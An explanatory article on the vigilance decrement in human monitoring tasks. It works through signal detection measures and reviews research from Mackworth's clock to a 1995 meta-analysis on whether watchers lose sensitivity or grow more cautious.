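# The vigilance decrement: loss of sensitivity or growing caution?

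## What is the vigilance decrement, and what could cause it?

The vigilance decrement is the fall in the share of signals that a person detects as they spend longer on a vigilance task. In such a task, a person watches a long stream of events and must report the occasional signal and ignore the rest, which are called non-signals or noise. Production line inspectors, air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators and hospital staff who monitor vital signs all do this kind of work.

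Researchers have found the decrement repeatedly since the 1940s, and hardly anyone doubts that it is real, but they disagree about what it consists of. Someone who misses more signals in the second half-hour than in the first may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals. Or the signals may look as distinct as ever, but the watcher has become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. The watcher may also have been thinking about something else for part of the time. A count of missed signals is equally consistent with all three explanations, so researchers have relied on other evidence, mainly how often watchers report signals that were not there.

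### Mackworth's clock

The laboratory work began with a military problem. During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blip of a German submarine. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes them as well trained and obviously motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, and the submarines went on to attack Allied shipping. In 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the practical question was how long a radar operator's shift should be.

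Mackworth built a simplified task that kept the tedium of the radar watch. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, imitating the sweep on a radar screen. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, and this double jump was the signal the watcher had to report. Some people watched for two hours without a break, others for one hour or for two half-hours with a rest between them.

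Shalev gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. Both could be right if each half-hour had 12 double jumps within 20 minutes, followed by a gap. Either way, the signals were rare. At one step a second, 12 in 20 minutes is one double jump per hundred movements of the hand.

Mackworth described the results in a 1948 article and, at more length, in a 1950 report, *Researches on the measurement of human performance*. Detection fell during the first half-hour and did not recover while the watch went on. Accounts differ somewhat on how far it fell. Shalev calls the decline drastic. National Academies Press puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, followed by a more gradual decline over the rest of the two hours. Ten percent is a modest loss, whether it means percentage points or a tenth of the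 starting rate. The result was striking because the loss came so early, in a task that anyone could do well for a minute or two.

Averaging detection rates over half an hour probably understates how much they fall. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled the results of 37 studies with simple visual signals and complained that researchers usually reported detection in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, although most of the fall happens within the first 30. The average for the first block therefore already includes some of the decline. Many of the studies also lacked a reliable measure of how well the same people detected the signal before the watch began, which makes it hard to say how much their detection fell.

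Teichner found that when the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. The loss was larger when the signal involved movement, which he attributed to tired eyes. The jumping hand of Mackworth's clock is a moving signal, so some of the decrement he found may have had little to do with attention. Tired eyes cannot explain all of it, though, because a telephone message urging the watcher to try harder brought detection sharply back up in the middle of the watch.

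Later experimenters produced the decline much sooner. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend one such task for future work. Images appear one after another on a screen, most for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten for 1,120, and the watcher reports the long ones. Detection drops within three minutes. Shalev treats it as an open question whether a decline over minutes and a decline over an hour are the same phenomenon, so differing results from a three-minute experiment and a two-hour watch may not conflict.

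### Signal detection theory

Early researchers mostly counted detected signals and gave little thought to false reports. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), the British psychologist Donald Broadbent admitted this at a symposium in 1961 and attributed it to an implicit faith in the "guessing correction". A researcher using this correction assumes that false reports are guesses made when the watcher has detected nothing, estimates the guessing rate from the non-signals, and subtracts the lucky guesses from the score. Broadbent argued for a different account of false reports, signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in print in 1963.

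The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. For the clock, this evidence is how long the jump looked. The same physical jump looks longer at some times than at others because of random variation in the eye and the brain, and perhaps in the apparatus. Over many events, the evidence from non-signals therefore forms a bell curve around a low average, and the evidence from signals forms another around a higher average. Where the curves overlap, an ordinary step that happened to look long and a double jump that happened to look short give the same impression, and the watcher cannot tell them apart by trying harder at that moment.

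So the watcher needs a rule, and in the theory that rule is to report an event only if the evidence exceeds a cutoff called the criterion. Each signal is then either a hit, if the watcher reports it, or a miss, and each non-signal is either a false alarm, if the watcher reports it, or a correct rejection. Two rates therefore describe all four outcomes: the hit rate H, which is the share of signals reported, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of non-signals reported.

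From these two numbers one can work back to the curves. The standard version of the theory gives both curves the same spread and uses that spread, one standard deviation, as the unit of measurement. Put the average of the non-signal curve at 0 and the average of the signal curve at d′ (read "d prime"). The distance d′ is the watcher's sensitivity. Now write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. If 5% of non-signals exceed the cutoff, the cutoff must lie 1.64 above the non-signal average, or −z(F). If 80% of signals exceed it, it must lie 0.84 below the signal average, or z(H) below it. The distance between the averages is the sum of the two:

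d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For this watcher d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or 2.49 before rounding. There are two common ways to express where the cutoff lies. One is its distance c from the point halfway between the two averages:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A watcher with c = 0 makes misses and false alarms at equal rates. A watcher with a positive c is conservative and demands more evidence before reporting a signal, missing more signals in order to avoid false alarms. Here c is 0.40.

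The other is β, a likelihood ratio. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, describes it as the value of that ratio which divides "yes" from "no". Take an event with evidence exactly at the cutoff, and ask how many times more probable that evidence is if the event was a signal than if it was not. Geometrically this is the height of the signal curve at the cutoff divided by the height of the non-signal curve. With two bell curves of equal spread the algebra comes out neatly:

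ln β = c · d′

For the example, 0.40 × 2.49 is about 1, and β is about 2.7.

The ratio of hits to false alarms is a different quantity from β, though people sometimes describe β that way, as Klein and Feltmate do in retelling Broadbent's explanation. In the example, the ratio would be 80 divided by 5, or 16. A watcher who reports 95% of signals and 20% of non-signals has the same d′ of 2.49 but is liberal, with c at −0.40 and β at 0.37, and the ratio is still 4.75. The ratio is above 1 for anyone who can tell signals from non-signals at all, so it cannot mark the boundary between caution and readiness to report.

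A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. If sensitivity stays fixed while the cutoff moves from very strict to very lax, the watcher's results trace a curve that bows upwards from the bottom left corner (no reports) to the top right (everything reported). Someone who cannot tell signals from non-signals moves along the straight diagonal between those corners, and a larger d′ means a curve that bows further from the diagonal. β is the slope of the curve at the point set by the watcher's cutoff.

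The theory also has something to say about where the cutoff ought to be. The best value of β, in the formula that Gawron gives, depends on how rare signals are and on what each outcome is worth:

best β = [P(non-signal) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Suppose that one event in a hundred is a signal, as on Mackworth's clock by Shalev's figures, and that the two kinds of error matter equally. The best β is then 99. A watcher with a d′ of 2.49 who adopted it would make the fewest errors overall, while reporting only about 27% of the signals and one non-signal in a thousand. The cutoff in the example, with its β of 2.7, is best only if the stake on each signal is about 36 times the stake on each non-signal. So a watcher who becomes more conservative during a watch may not be making a mistake. That depends on the payoffs,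 which are often vague in experiments.

Critics objected to this early on. Gawron lists doubts that Broadbent himself published in 1971: the curves may not be bell-shaped or equally wide, the evidence may not fall on a single scale, and real observers are neither fully rational nor aware of the likelihood ratio for every event. Teichner left signal detection measures out of his review, arguing that the theory assumes exact knowledge of how probable signals are, which nobody acquires in a short practice session. This objection seems too strong. Knowledge of the probabilities matters for predicting the best cutoff, but d′ and c can be calculated from a person's hits and false alarms even if that person chose the cutoff badly. The assumption about the curves is harder to dismiss, because if the signal curve is wider than the non-signal curve, a change in the cutoff alone will alter the calculated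 d′.

### One fall in hits, several explanations

If the watcher who starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms later drops to 65% hits, the decrement is 15 percentage points. How the false-alarm rate changes depends on the cause.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| Only the criterion has moved | 65% | 1.8% | 2.49 | 0.86 | 8.4 |
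| Only discrimination has weakened | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 | 3.6 |
| No response on 19% of events | 65% | 4.1% | 2.13 | 0.68 | 4.2 |

Suppose that only the criterion has moved. The curves are unchanged, but the watcher now wants more evidence before reporting, so the cutoff has shifted from 1.64 to 2.10 above the non-signal average. This conservative shift lowers the hit rate by 15 percentage points and removes nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. On the ROC graph, the watcher has moved down the same curve towards the bottom left corner. The usual formula for the old guessing correction, (H − F)/(1 − F), gives a "true" detection rate of 79% at the start and 64% later, so a researcher who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the watcher had become worse at seeing the signals.

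If discrimination has weakened instead, the signal curve has moved closer to the non-signal curve. Double jumps stand out less than they did, while ordinary steps look the same. With the cutoff in the same place, false alarms stay at 5% and d′ drops to 2.03. The c column rises from 0.40 to 0.63, but this doesn't mean that the watcher has become more conservative. The cutoff is still 1.64 above the non-signal average. c rises because it is measured from the halfway point between the curves, which moved down with the signal curve. The shift in the signal curve also raises β.

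False alarms can rise when sensitivity falls. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a loss of sensitivity as lowering hits and raising false alarms, which happens if the watcher adjusts the cutoff to keep c at 0.40. Hits of 65% then go with false alarms of about 12% and a d′ of 1.57, whereas keeping β constant would give false alarms of about 7%. False alarms also rise if the loss comes from extra noise that makes ordinary steps begin to look odd too. A report that "the criterion did not change" therefore depends on which index the researchers chose.

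The last row of the table is for a watcher whose mind has wandered. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett, whose 1963 review Klein and Feltmate discuss, proposed that the watcher in effect decides from moment to moment whether to attend to the display. Suppose the watcher makes no response on just under 19% of events and performs exactly as at the start on the rest. Hits and false alarms both shrink by the same proportion, to 65% and 4.1%. The watcher's sensitivity and caution are unchanged whenever they are attending, but the formulas give a d′ of 2.13 and a c of 0.68, as if the watcher had lost some sensitivity and become somewhat more cautious. Klein and Feltmate warn about this confusion.

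The ROC graph shows where the false result comes from. Inattention of this kind moves the watcher along a straight line from the starting point towards the bottom left corner, because the average mixes normal performance with no reports at all. The curve for a d′ of 2.49 bows above that line, so the averaged point falls beneath it, on the curve of a less sensitive watcher. (If people sometimes press the button during such moments, as they may, the numbers come out differently again.)

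Telling these cases apart takes a lot of data. If each block of a watch contains 1,000 non-signals, a watcher might make 50 false alarms in the first block. In a later block, the watcher would make about 18 if only the criterion had moved, 50 if the signals had faded and the criterion had stayed in place, and 41 if attention had been absent for part of the time. Chance alone moves a count of 50 up or down by about seven. One person's results should therefore show the criterion shift, but usually not the difference between 50 and 41. To detect that difference, experimenters need many watchers or a different kind of measurement.

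### Why the cause matters

A supervisor who wants to restore the 80% hit rate might tell the watcher to report anything doubtful. If the criterion is all that moved, this works, and false alarms only return to the original 5%. Giving the watcher better information about how often signals occur, or penalizing misses more heavily, might have the same effect.

If discrimination has weakened to a d′ of 2.03, the same instruction can still raise hits to 80%, but false alarms then rise to about 12%. When one event in a hundred is a signal, that is roughly 15 false alarms for every hit, compared with six at the start of the watch, and the people who follow up the reports may well stop taking them seriously. It would be better to change the display so that signals are stronger or stay in view longer, since National Academies Press' review of the experiments found that such signals are easier to detect.

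Asking for less caution is almost useless for the watcher whose attention is absent on 19% of events. While those lapses continue, hits cannot go above 81%, however low the watcher sets the criterion. Even reaching 80% would require catching more than 98% of the signals that come while the watcher is attending, and a criterion low enough for that would produce false alarms on 30% of all non-signals. A brighter signal helps only if it is strong enough to bring the watcher's attention back. A rest might also restore attention, or a second person could take over the watch.

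## What did the first signal detection analyses find?

The first researchers to apply signal detection theory to the vigilance decrement reached opposite conclusions. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that people grew more cautious during a watch but stayed just as good at telling signals from non-signals. In the same year Jane Mackworth (not the Mackworth who built the clock test) and M. M. Taylor reported that people became worse at telling them apart. Each side got the same result in later experiments, so the difference probably lay in the tasks. Researchers spent much of the next fifteen years trying to identify which feature of the tasks was responsible.

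### The case against the guessing correction

Broadbent began his argument for the new theory at the 1961 symposium with an observation by W. P. Colquhoun. In some of Colquhoun's studies, false reports rose and fell with correct detections, and the Royal Navy had similar results, according to Klein and Feltmate.

The guessing correction does not easily explain this. If the watcher in the earlier example only guesses less often, so that false alarms drop from 5% to 1.8%, they lose just a few lucky guesses and hits barely fall from 80%. For hits to fall to 65%, the watcher must also have become worse at detecting signals, and these two changes would have to keep happening together in different studies. A single shift of the criterion would produce both the drop in hits and the drop in false alarms.

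Broadbent and Gregory tested the two accounts with confidence ratings, in which watchers say whether they saw a signal and how sure they are. The experimenter first counts only the confident "yes" answers, which gives the hit and false-alarm rates for a strict criterion. Adding the doubtful "yes" answers gives the rates for a laxer criterion, and so on. Each block of a watch therefore yields several points on the ROC graph. If false reports are guesses, the points should lie on a straight line to the top right corner. Under signal detection theory, they should lie on a bowed curve, and a watcher who has only become more cautious should stay on the same curve later in the watch. Broadbent told the symposium that the data fit a shift of the criterion and not the guessing account.

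The idea was still new, and Broadbent explained it at a blackboard. One participant in the discussion described people who made fewer false reports and more correct ones after a day's practice, and supposed Broadbent would say their criterion had become stricter. Broadbent disagreed, because a stricter criterion lowers both rates, and drew the two curves moving apart. But he strongly suspected that changes in the criterion explained why performance falls during a watch and recovers after a rest.

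### Broadbent and Gregory: more caution, the same sensitivity

*Vigilance considered as a statistical decision* (1963) reported experiments on how loud noise and time on the task affect people watching for lights or listening for sounds. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter with time. But Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in this study. With d′ fixed, a stricter criterion must reduce hits, although the drop can be too small to notice. The experiments were therefore evidence that people grow more cautious during a watch, but they couldn't show that caution causes the vigilance decrement, because they found no decrement.

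Their 1965 study gave a clearer test of sensitivity. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash. Signals came between one and about 3.5 times a minute, depending on the experiment, and made up roughly 6% to 20% of the flashes, compared with about 1% of the movements on Norman Mackworth's clock. After every flash, the watcher had to report whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory found "no indication whatever of a fall in d′" during watches in quiet conditions.

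### Mackworth and Taylor: a fall in sensitivity

Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand moved continuously except for occasional pauses of about a fifth of a second, which were the signals. They tried several versions of the task, from easy to hard, and d′ fell during the watch in all of them. It fell even when people knew how the signals were distributed over time.

Sensitivity also fell in a forced-choice version of the task, which is harder to explain by growing caution. The watcher knows that a signal has occurred and has to say which of several intervals it came in. Because they must always answer, reluctance to report cannot lower the score, but inattention can. For example, someone with a d′ of 2 picks the right one of two intervals 92% of the time. If their mind is elsewhere on a fifth of the trials and they guess on those, they are right 84% of the time, which the standard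 formula converts to a d′ of 1.4. The forced-choice result therefore rules out caution as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the signals became harder to see.

The continuous clock also made it hard to calculate a false-alarm rate, which requires a count of non-signals, because a smoothly moving hand has no separate non-signals to count. Mackworth and Taylor painted white marks on the clock face five seconds apart, told people that no interval would contain more than one pause, and asked them to respond only as the hand passed a mark. Each interval without a pause counted as one non-signal. But people may decide several times a second whether the hand has stopped. If so, there were about 25 times as many non-signals as Mackworth and Taylor counted, and the published values of d′ were too low.

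To find out whether this affected the decline, Jane Mackworth, in *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965), let people respond as soon as they saw a pause. Groups of seven housewives sat in separate booths and watched the clock on television monitors for an hour, with 180 pauses at intervals of 10 to 30 seconds. She encouraged them to respond even when unsure. She then calculated d′ twice, once assuming that people made a decision every five seconds and once assuming that they made one in every period the length of a pause. She did the same for two earlier groups who had responded only at the marks.

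| Clock face and length of pause | Responses allowed | Hits, first and last 10 minutes | False alarms, first and last 10 minutes | Fall in d′, short decision interval | Fall in d′, five-second interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks, 0.25 s | At any time | 72%, 59% | 0.18%, 0.16% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two marks, 0.17 s | At any time | 76%, 58% | 0.3%, 0.5% | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Twelve marks, 0.17 s (40 minutes only) | At the marks | 79%, 59% | 4.8%, 3.8% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
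| Twelve marks, 0.17 s | At the marks | 70%, 44% | 1.4%, 1.4% | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The false-alarm percentages assume the short interval in the first two rows and five seconds in the last two. The choice of interval changes d′ substantially but has little effect on how far it falls, so the decline does not result from the way Mackworth and Taylor counted non-signals.

The last row is the most informative because hits fell by 26 percentage points while false alarms ended where they began. If only the criterion had moved, false alarms should have dropped from 1.4% to about 0.2%, or from 1.3 to 0.2 per person in ten minutes. Inattention is harder to rule out. If people had stopped attending for part of the time, false alarms would have fallen only to about 0.9%, which is within the 0.8% to 1.9% range over which the group's rate varied between ten-minute periods.

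### Attempts to explain the disagreement

Klein and Feltmate suggest that the rate of responding may have mattered. They say that Mackworth and Taylor's watchers responded every five seconds, and those in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 study about once a minute or less. This explanation seems unlikely. Mackworth and Taylor's watchers had an opportunity to respond every five seconds but, judging by Mackworth's figures for the same procedure, responded only two or three times a minute. And the watchers in the 1965 flash experiments responded every 3.5 seconds, yet their d′ held steady.

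Broadbent and Gregory suggested instead that sensitivity may fall in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments, while in other tasks people merely become reluctant to report doubtful signals. They called this only the "least improbable" explanation, and Klein and Feltmate reject it as highly unlikely. In Mackworth and Taylor's experiments, d′ fell whether the task was easy (a d′ of about 3) or hard (about 1), and Broadbent and Gregory's discriminations were in the middle of that range. If difficulty explained the loss, Broadbent and Gregory's participants should have lost sensitivity too.

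That is a good argument against overall difficulty as the explanation. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, also found no simple relation between difficulty and decline. People who could tell two visual stimuli apart 90% of the time in a separate test showed no decrement. Those at 75% declined sharply, but those at 60%, who had the hardest discrimination, declined less than the 75% group.

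Still, "difficult sensory adjustment" may mean something other than a low d′. Two tasks can both have a d′ of 2, one because the signal is only slightly brighter than the other flashes and the other because the eyes have to follow a moving hand and may be badly placed when it stops. Teichner's finding that detection falls further with moving signals is at least compatible with this distinction. Comparing d′ across the two laboratories can't settle the question. Changing one feature of the task at a time was more useful, and Jane Mackworth went on to do this.

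### Faster flashes and a jumping hand

In another study published in 1965, Jane Mackworth used flashes of light, with an occasional brighter flash as the signal, much as Broadbent and Gregory had done. d′ fell during the watch when the ordinary flashes came quickly, but not when they came more slowly. This task has no moving hand to follow, so eye movements can't be the only source of a decline in sensitivity. Perhaps Broadbent and Gregory found no such decline because their flashes, at 17 a minute, came too slowly.

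Reece complains that this experiment confounded several variables, and describes a common form of the problem in event-rate research. Adding non-signals while keeping the number of signals the same raises the event rate, but it also makes signals a smaller share of events. In a 1964 experiment by Jerison and Pickett, people watched for 15 signals in 80 minutes. They detected about 90% at the slow event rate and about 30% at the fast one, but signals had also dropped from 3.7% to 0.6% of events. Rarer signals justify a stricter criterion, which could account for many of the extra misses. The confound matters less for Jane Mackworth's result, because a change in the criterion should not change d′, at least where there are enough false alarms to measure d′ properly.

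In 1968 she compared the continuous clock with the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had used. Sensitivity declined only with the continuous clock. Both clocks have moving hands, so movement alone is evidently not enough to cause the decline. One difference is that the continuous hand can pause at any moment, so the watcher can't safely look away, whereas the jumping hand gives the watcher a definite moment to look. The result also implies that the decline Norman Mackworth originally found may have been due more to caution or inattention than to a loss of sensitivity.

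Event rate doesn't explain this comparison very well, because a high rate was apparently not enough to produce a loss of sensitivity. When Jane Mackworth ran the jumping clock at its original speed, d′ held steady at 60 events a minute, more than three times the rate of Broadbent and Gregory's flashes. In a study reported in 1969, Alan Baddeley and Colquhoun showed a row of six disks every two seconds, and the signal was a row with one disk slightly larger than the others. Signals made up between 2% and 36% of events, depending on the condition. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall with time and β rose modestly, but d′ did not change.

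By 1971 Broadbent no longer thought that the criterion explained everything. In *Decision and Stress* he expected d′ to fall when events come quickly or when brief signals come at unexpected times, but only the criterion to become stricter when brief signals occur among slow events. He expected no decline in detection if signals stay in view. He added that no single theory would cover all the findings.

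### The reviews of 1970 and 1977

John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence with Alfred Kristofferson in 1970. They sorted the studies by whether they found a decline in sensitivity, under the headings "no", "yes" and "yes and no". They placed Broadbent and Gregory's two studies and more than ten others under "no". Mackworth and Taylor's 1963 paper and five other studies by one or both of them, all using the continuous clock, went under "yes". Jane Mackworth's comparisons of event rates and of clocks went under "yes and no", with three other studies.

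The repeated results with the continuous clock make it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke. But almost all the clear evidence for a loss of sensitivity came from one apparatus and two researchers, so it was unclear how far the finding applied to other kinds of watching.

Swets and Kristofferson advised experimenters to make their procedures more like those of ordinary laboratory studies of perception. They recommended using signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2, having higher false-alarm rates (above about 2%), and trying to obtain whole ROC curves. When false alarms are rare, one more or fewer can change the estimates substantially. If a watcher makes two false alarms in 500 non-signals in one block and one in the next, with the same hit rate, calculated d′ rises by 0.23 and β nearly doubles. At ten false alarms in 500, one more or fewer changes d′ by only about 0.04.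 If a watcher makes no false alarms, d′ can't be calculated without some correction. The problem remained in 2025, when Skinner and Giesbrecht complained that commonly used tasks produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates.

Harry Jerison was sceptical of this advice. He recalled the psychologist Don Norman telling him to change the task so that people would make more false alarms. Jerison thought this might remove the features that make a vigilance task a test of sustained attention. He also took the rarity of false alarms as a hint that signal detection theory might be the wrong theory of vigilance, or only part of the right one. His concern about realism was reasonable. An experiment in which a fifth of the events are signals and people must answer every 3.5 seconds gives good estimates of d′, but it is very different from a radar watch in which targets rarely appear.

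Swets returned to the question at a second symposium, held in Italy in 1976 and published in 1977. By then there were some 30 further studies, about half of them from industry. He concluded that a fall in sensitivity "cannot be taken for granted" and was not very likely across the usual range of displays. The criterion consistently became stricter over time, which often accounted for the whole decline in hits and almost always for part of it.

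The second conclusion calls for caution. Reece, who read the literature as showing that d′ usually stays constant while β rises, noted that β values were sometimes too high to be meaningful and recommended looking only at how they changed. A high β can make sense when signals are rare, but estimates based on one or two false alarms are very unstable. A later article, *Measures and interpretations of vigilance performance*, objects more radically that virtually all the evidence for a stricter criterion rests on estimates of β. An analysis without the technical assumptions of signal detection theory suggested that watchers' criteria are not biased towards either answer, even when signals are rare. If so, Swets's consistent result may partly reflect the use of the same measure across studies. However, hits and false alarms do often fall together, and this observation doesn't depend on β.

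Where d′ did fall significantly, Swets put the loss at about 20%, close to the losses of roughly 11% to 25% in the table's four continuous-clock groups. A loss of about that size cut hits from 80% to 65% in the earlier example. Sensitivity may have declined in only a minority of tasks, but in those it could account for a substantial decrement without any change in caution. Swets added in a footnote that Raja Parasuraman, in a paper for the same symposium, had found that in these exceptions events came no more than 2.5 seconds apart and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

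## In which tasks does the ability to discriminate decline?

Parasuraman and D. R. Davies wrote the paper that Swets mentioned, *A Taxonomic Analysis of Vigilance Performance* (1977), which Klein and Feltmate consider probably the most influential of the symposium. Parasuraman and Davies gathered the studies that reported some measure of sensitivity and classified the tasks by whether people watched or listened, whether they monitored one source of events or several, whether the events came quickly or slowly, and whether the comparisons were successive or simultaneous.

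A factory inspector looking for underfilled bottles illustrates this last distinction. If every bottle has a fill line on the glass, the task is simultaneous, because the inspector can see both the liquid and the line it should reach. If the bottles have no line and pass one at a time, the task is successive, because the inspector has to compare each bottle with a memory of how full it should be. An underfilled bottle is missing the same amount of liquid in both tasks.

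As Swets noted, reliable declines in sensitivity occurred only in successive tasks with fast events, which Parasuraman and Davies defined as at least 24 a minute. Whether people watched or listened made no apparent difference, nor did the number of sources they monitored. Some studies of fast successive tasks found no decline.

This rule accounts for much of the earlier disagreement. Judging a flash against the remembered brightness of the others is a successive task, so the rule fits the flash experiments, in which sensitivity fell only with Jane Mackworth's fast flashes. It also explains why d′ held steady for Baddeley and Colquhoun's rows of disks, which came quickly but showed the larger disk beside five ordinary ones, making the comparison simultaneous. The jumping clock fits less well, because its watchers kept their sensitivity even though they had to judge each jump against a remembered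 one 60 times a minute. All these results were in print by 1977, so their agreement with the rule isn't independent evidence for it.

The choice between eyes and ears made no difference, even though people generally detect more signals by ear and perform more steadily over time. But according to National Academies Press, visual performance rises to the same level when the experimenter makes it impossible to look away from the display. A person's results with sights and sounds also agree better when both tasks require the same type of discrimination. The evidence on the number of sources is more confusing. Jerison had people monitor three displays and found a decline from the first signals, while Adams and his associates used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours. These results are for detection, so they don't separate a loss of sensitivity from growing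 caution.

### Louder tones and dimmer lights

Parasuraman tested the rule in two experiments published in 1979. In the first, four groups listened to sounds for 45 minutes after some practice. Two groups did a simultaneous task, in which they heard short bursts of noise and had to report any burst that contained a 1,000-hertz tone, so the tone and the noise arrived together. The other two groups did a successive task, in which they heard a 1,000-hertz tone every time and had to report any that was slightly louder than usual. In each task, one group heard 15 sounds a minute and the other heard 30.

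Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so roughly one sound in 15 was a signal at both rates. This avoided the problem with Jerison and Pickett's experiment, in which faster events also meant a smaller share of signals. After each sound, listeners chose one of four confidence ratings, so Parasuraman could calculate d′ for each 15-minute block from an ROC curve rather than from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

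Hits and false alarms both fell over the three blocks in all four groups. Klein and Feltmate say this was almost certainly due to a conservative shift, meaning that listeners became more cautious. Only the fast successive group, which listened for louder tones at 30 a minute, also became worse at telling the sounds apart, as measured by d′.

The slow groups provide weaker evidence than the fast ones. Each slow listener heard about 15 signals per block, compared with 30 at the fast rate, so their d′ estimates were noisier and a modest decline would have been easier to miss. The two fast groups heard the same number of signals, which makes the difference between them more convincing. But their tasks differed in more than memory, since one group picked out a tone from noise and the other judged loudness. That may be why sensitivity held up in the noise task.

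The second experiment dealt with this by using three tasks in which two circular lights flashed together. In the successive task, the signal was a flash in which both lights were slightly dimmer than usual, so the watcher had nothing on the display to compare them with. In one simultaneous task, only one light was dimmer. In the other, a small circle appeared in the centre of one light. Klein and Feltmate give the flash rate as 30 times per second, but they almost certainly meant 30 times per minute, the fast rate of the first experiment, because nobody could judge 30 separate flashes a second.

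Hits declined in all three tasks, but d′ declined only when both lights dimmed together. Since people had to judge brightness whether one light dimmed or both did, this is good evidence that being able to see the standard matters. However, the measurement was cruder than in the first experiment. The watchers only pressed a key when they detected a signal, so Parasuraman had to calculate d′ from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which requires assumptions about bell curves.

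Davies and Parasuraman explained the pattern with resource theory, arguing that holding a standard in memory uses some of the attention that watching requires. National Academies Press describes several later experiments that gave this some support. In them, faster events, unpredictable signal locations, or irregular timing hurt performance more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. With irregular timing, as with Jane Mackworth's continuous clock, the watcher has no safe moment to rest.

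### Blurred digits

In 1983 Keith Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Qiyuan Jiang found a loss of sensitivity in a task without this kind of memory requirement. They showed people a fast stream of blurred digits, and the signal was a zero. Performance began to decline within five minutes, far sooner than in most vigilance experiments.

Recognizing a zero requires memory only in the broad sense that people have known what one looks like since childhood. The watcher doesn't have to remember a particular brightness or loudness from one event to the next, so researchers counted the task as simultaneous. On that reading, the 1977 rule was too narrow, because poor visibility could apparently cause a loss of sensitivity, as having to remember a standard did in Parasuraman's experiments. Parasuraman and Mustapha Mouloua found something similar in 1987. Sensitivity declined in their successive task whether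 the signals were easy or hard to make out, but in their simultaneous task it declined only when the signals were hard to make out.

These results led to a broader version of the rule, in which sensitivity falls when the discrimination is demanding for any reason, such as a faint signal, a fast event rate, or a standard available only in memory. National Academies Press still presents such losses as confined to extremely demanding tasks, with growing caution as the usual explanation in other tasks. The broader rule is harder to test because two experimenters can easily disagree about whether a task is demanding, and a researcher who sees d′ fall may be tempted to conclude that the task was demanding.

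### The meta-analysis of 1995

Judi See and colleagues then combined the results of 42 studies that reported a measure of sensitivity, all published in English between 1980 and 1992. The studies covered 138 experimental conditions with adult watchers, and See and colleagues calculated how much sensitivity declined in each condition. They also added a distinction between sensory and symbolic tasks to the taxonomy. In a sensory task, the signal is a physical change, such as a brighter light. In a symbolic task, which they called cognitive, the watcher responds to letters, digits or other symbols.

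Sensitivity declined in the vast majority of the conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. See and colleagues concluded that the loss was genuine and much more common than researchers had believed. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the averages for each type of task:

| Comparison | Event rate | Stimuli | Number of conditions | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
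| Simultaneous | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Successive | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

These effect sizes are easy to misread. See and colleagues took the difference between sensitivity in the first and last periods of a watch and divided it by the square root of the mean square error for the effect of time. This error term reflects how much people differ in the way their sensitivity changes. The more familiar Cohen's d divides by how much people differ in sensitivity itself, which is usually a larger number, because some people are better than others throughout. If scores have the same spread in every period and correlate at r between periods, the two are related by:

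effect size in the table = Cohen's d / √(1 − r)

An effect size of 0.71 is equivalent to a Cohen's d of 0.50 if the correlation is 0.5, but only 0.32 if it is 0.8. These effect sizes are in standard deviations, not units of d′. If the standard deviation of d′ between people was 0.5, for example, d′ fell by 0.25 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. For a watcher who started with a d′ of 2.49, that is a loss of 10% or less. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that sensitivity often declines than that the decline is large.

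Several of the averages also come from very few conditions, including one from a single condition, one from three and one from five. The 138 conditions come from only 42 studies, an average of more than three per study, so one laboratory's methods could have influenced a whole row. The rows account for 136 of the conditions, and their average, weighted by the number of conditions, is 0.64, while the reported overall figure is 0.71. See and colleagues may have weighted the overall figure differently, for instance by the number of people in each condition.

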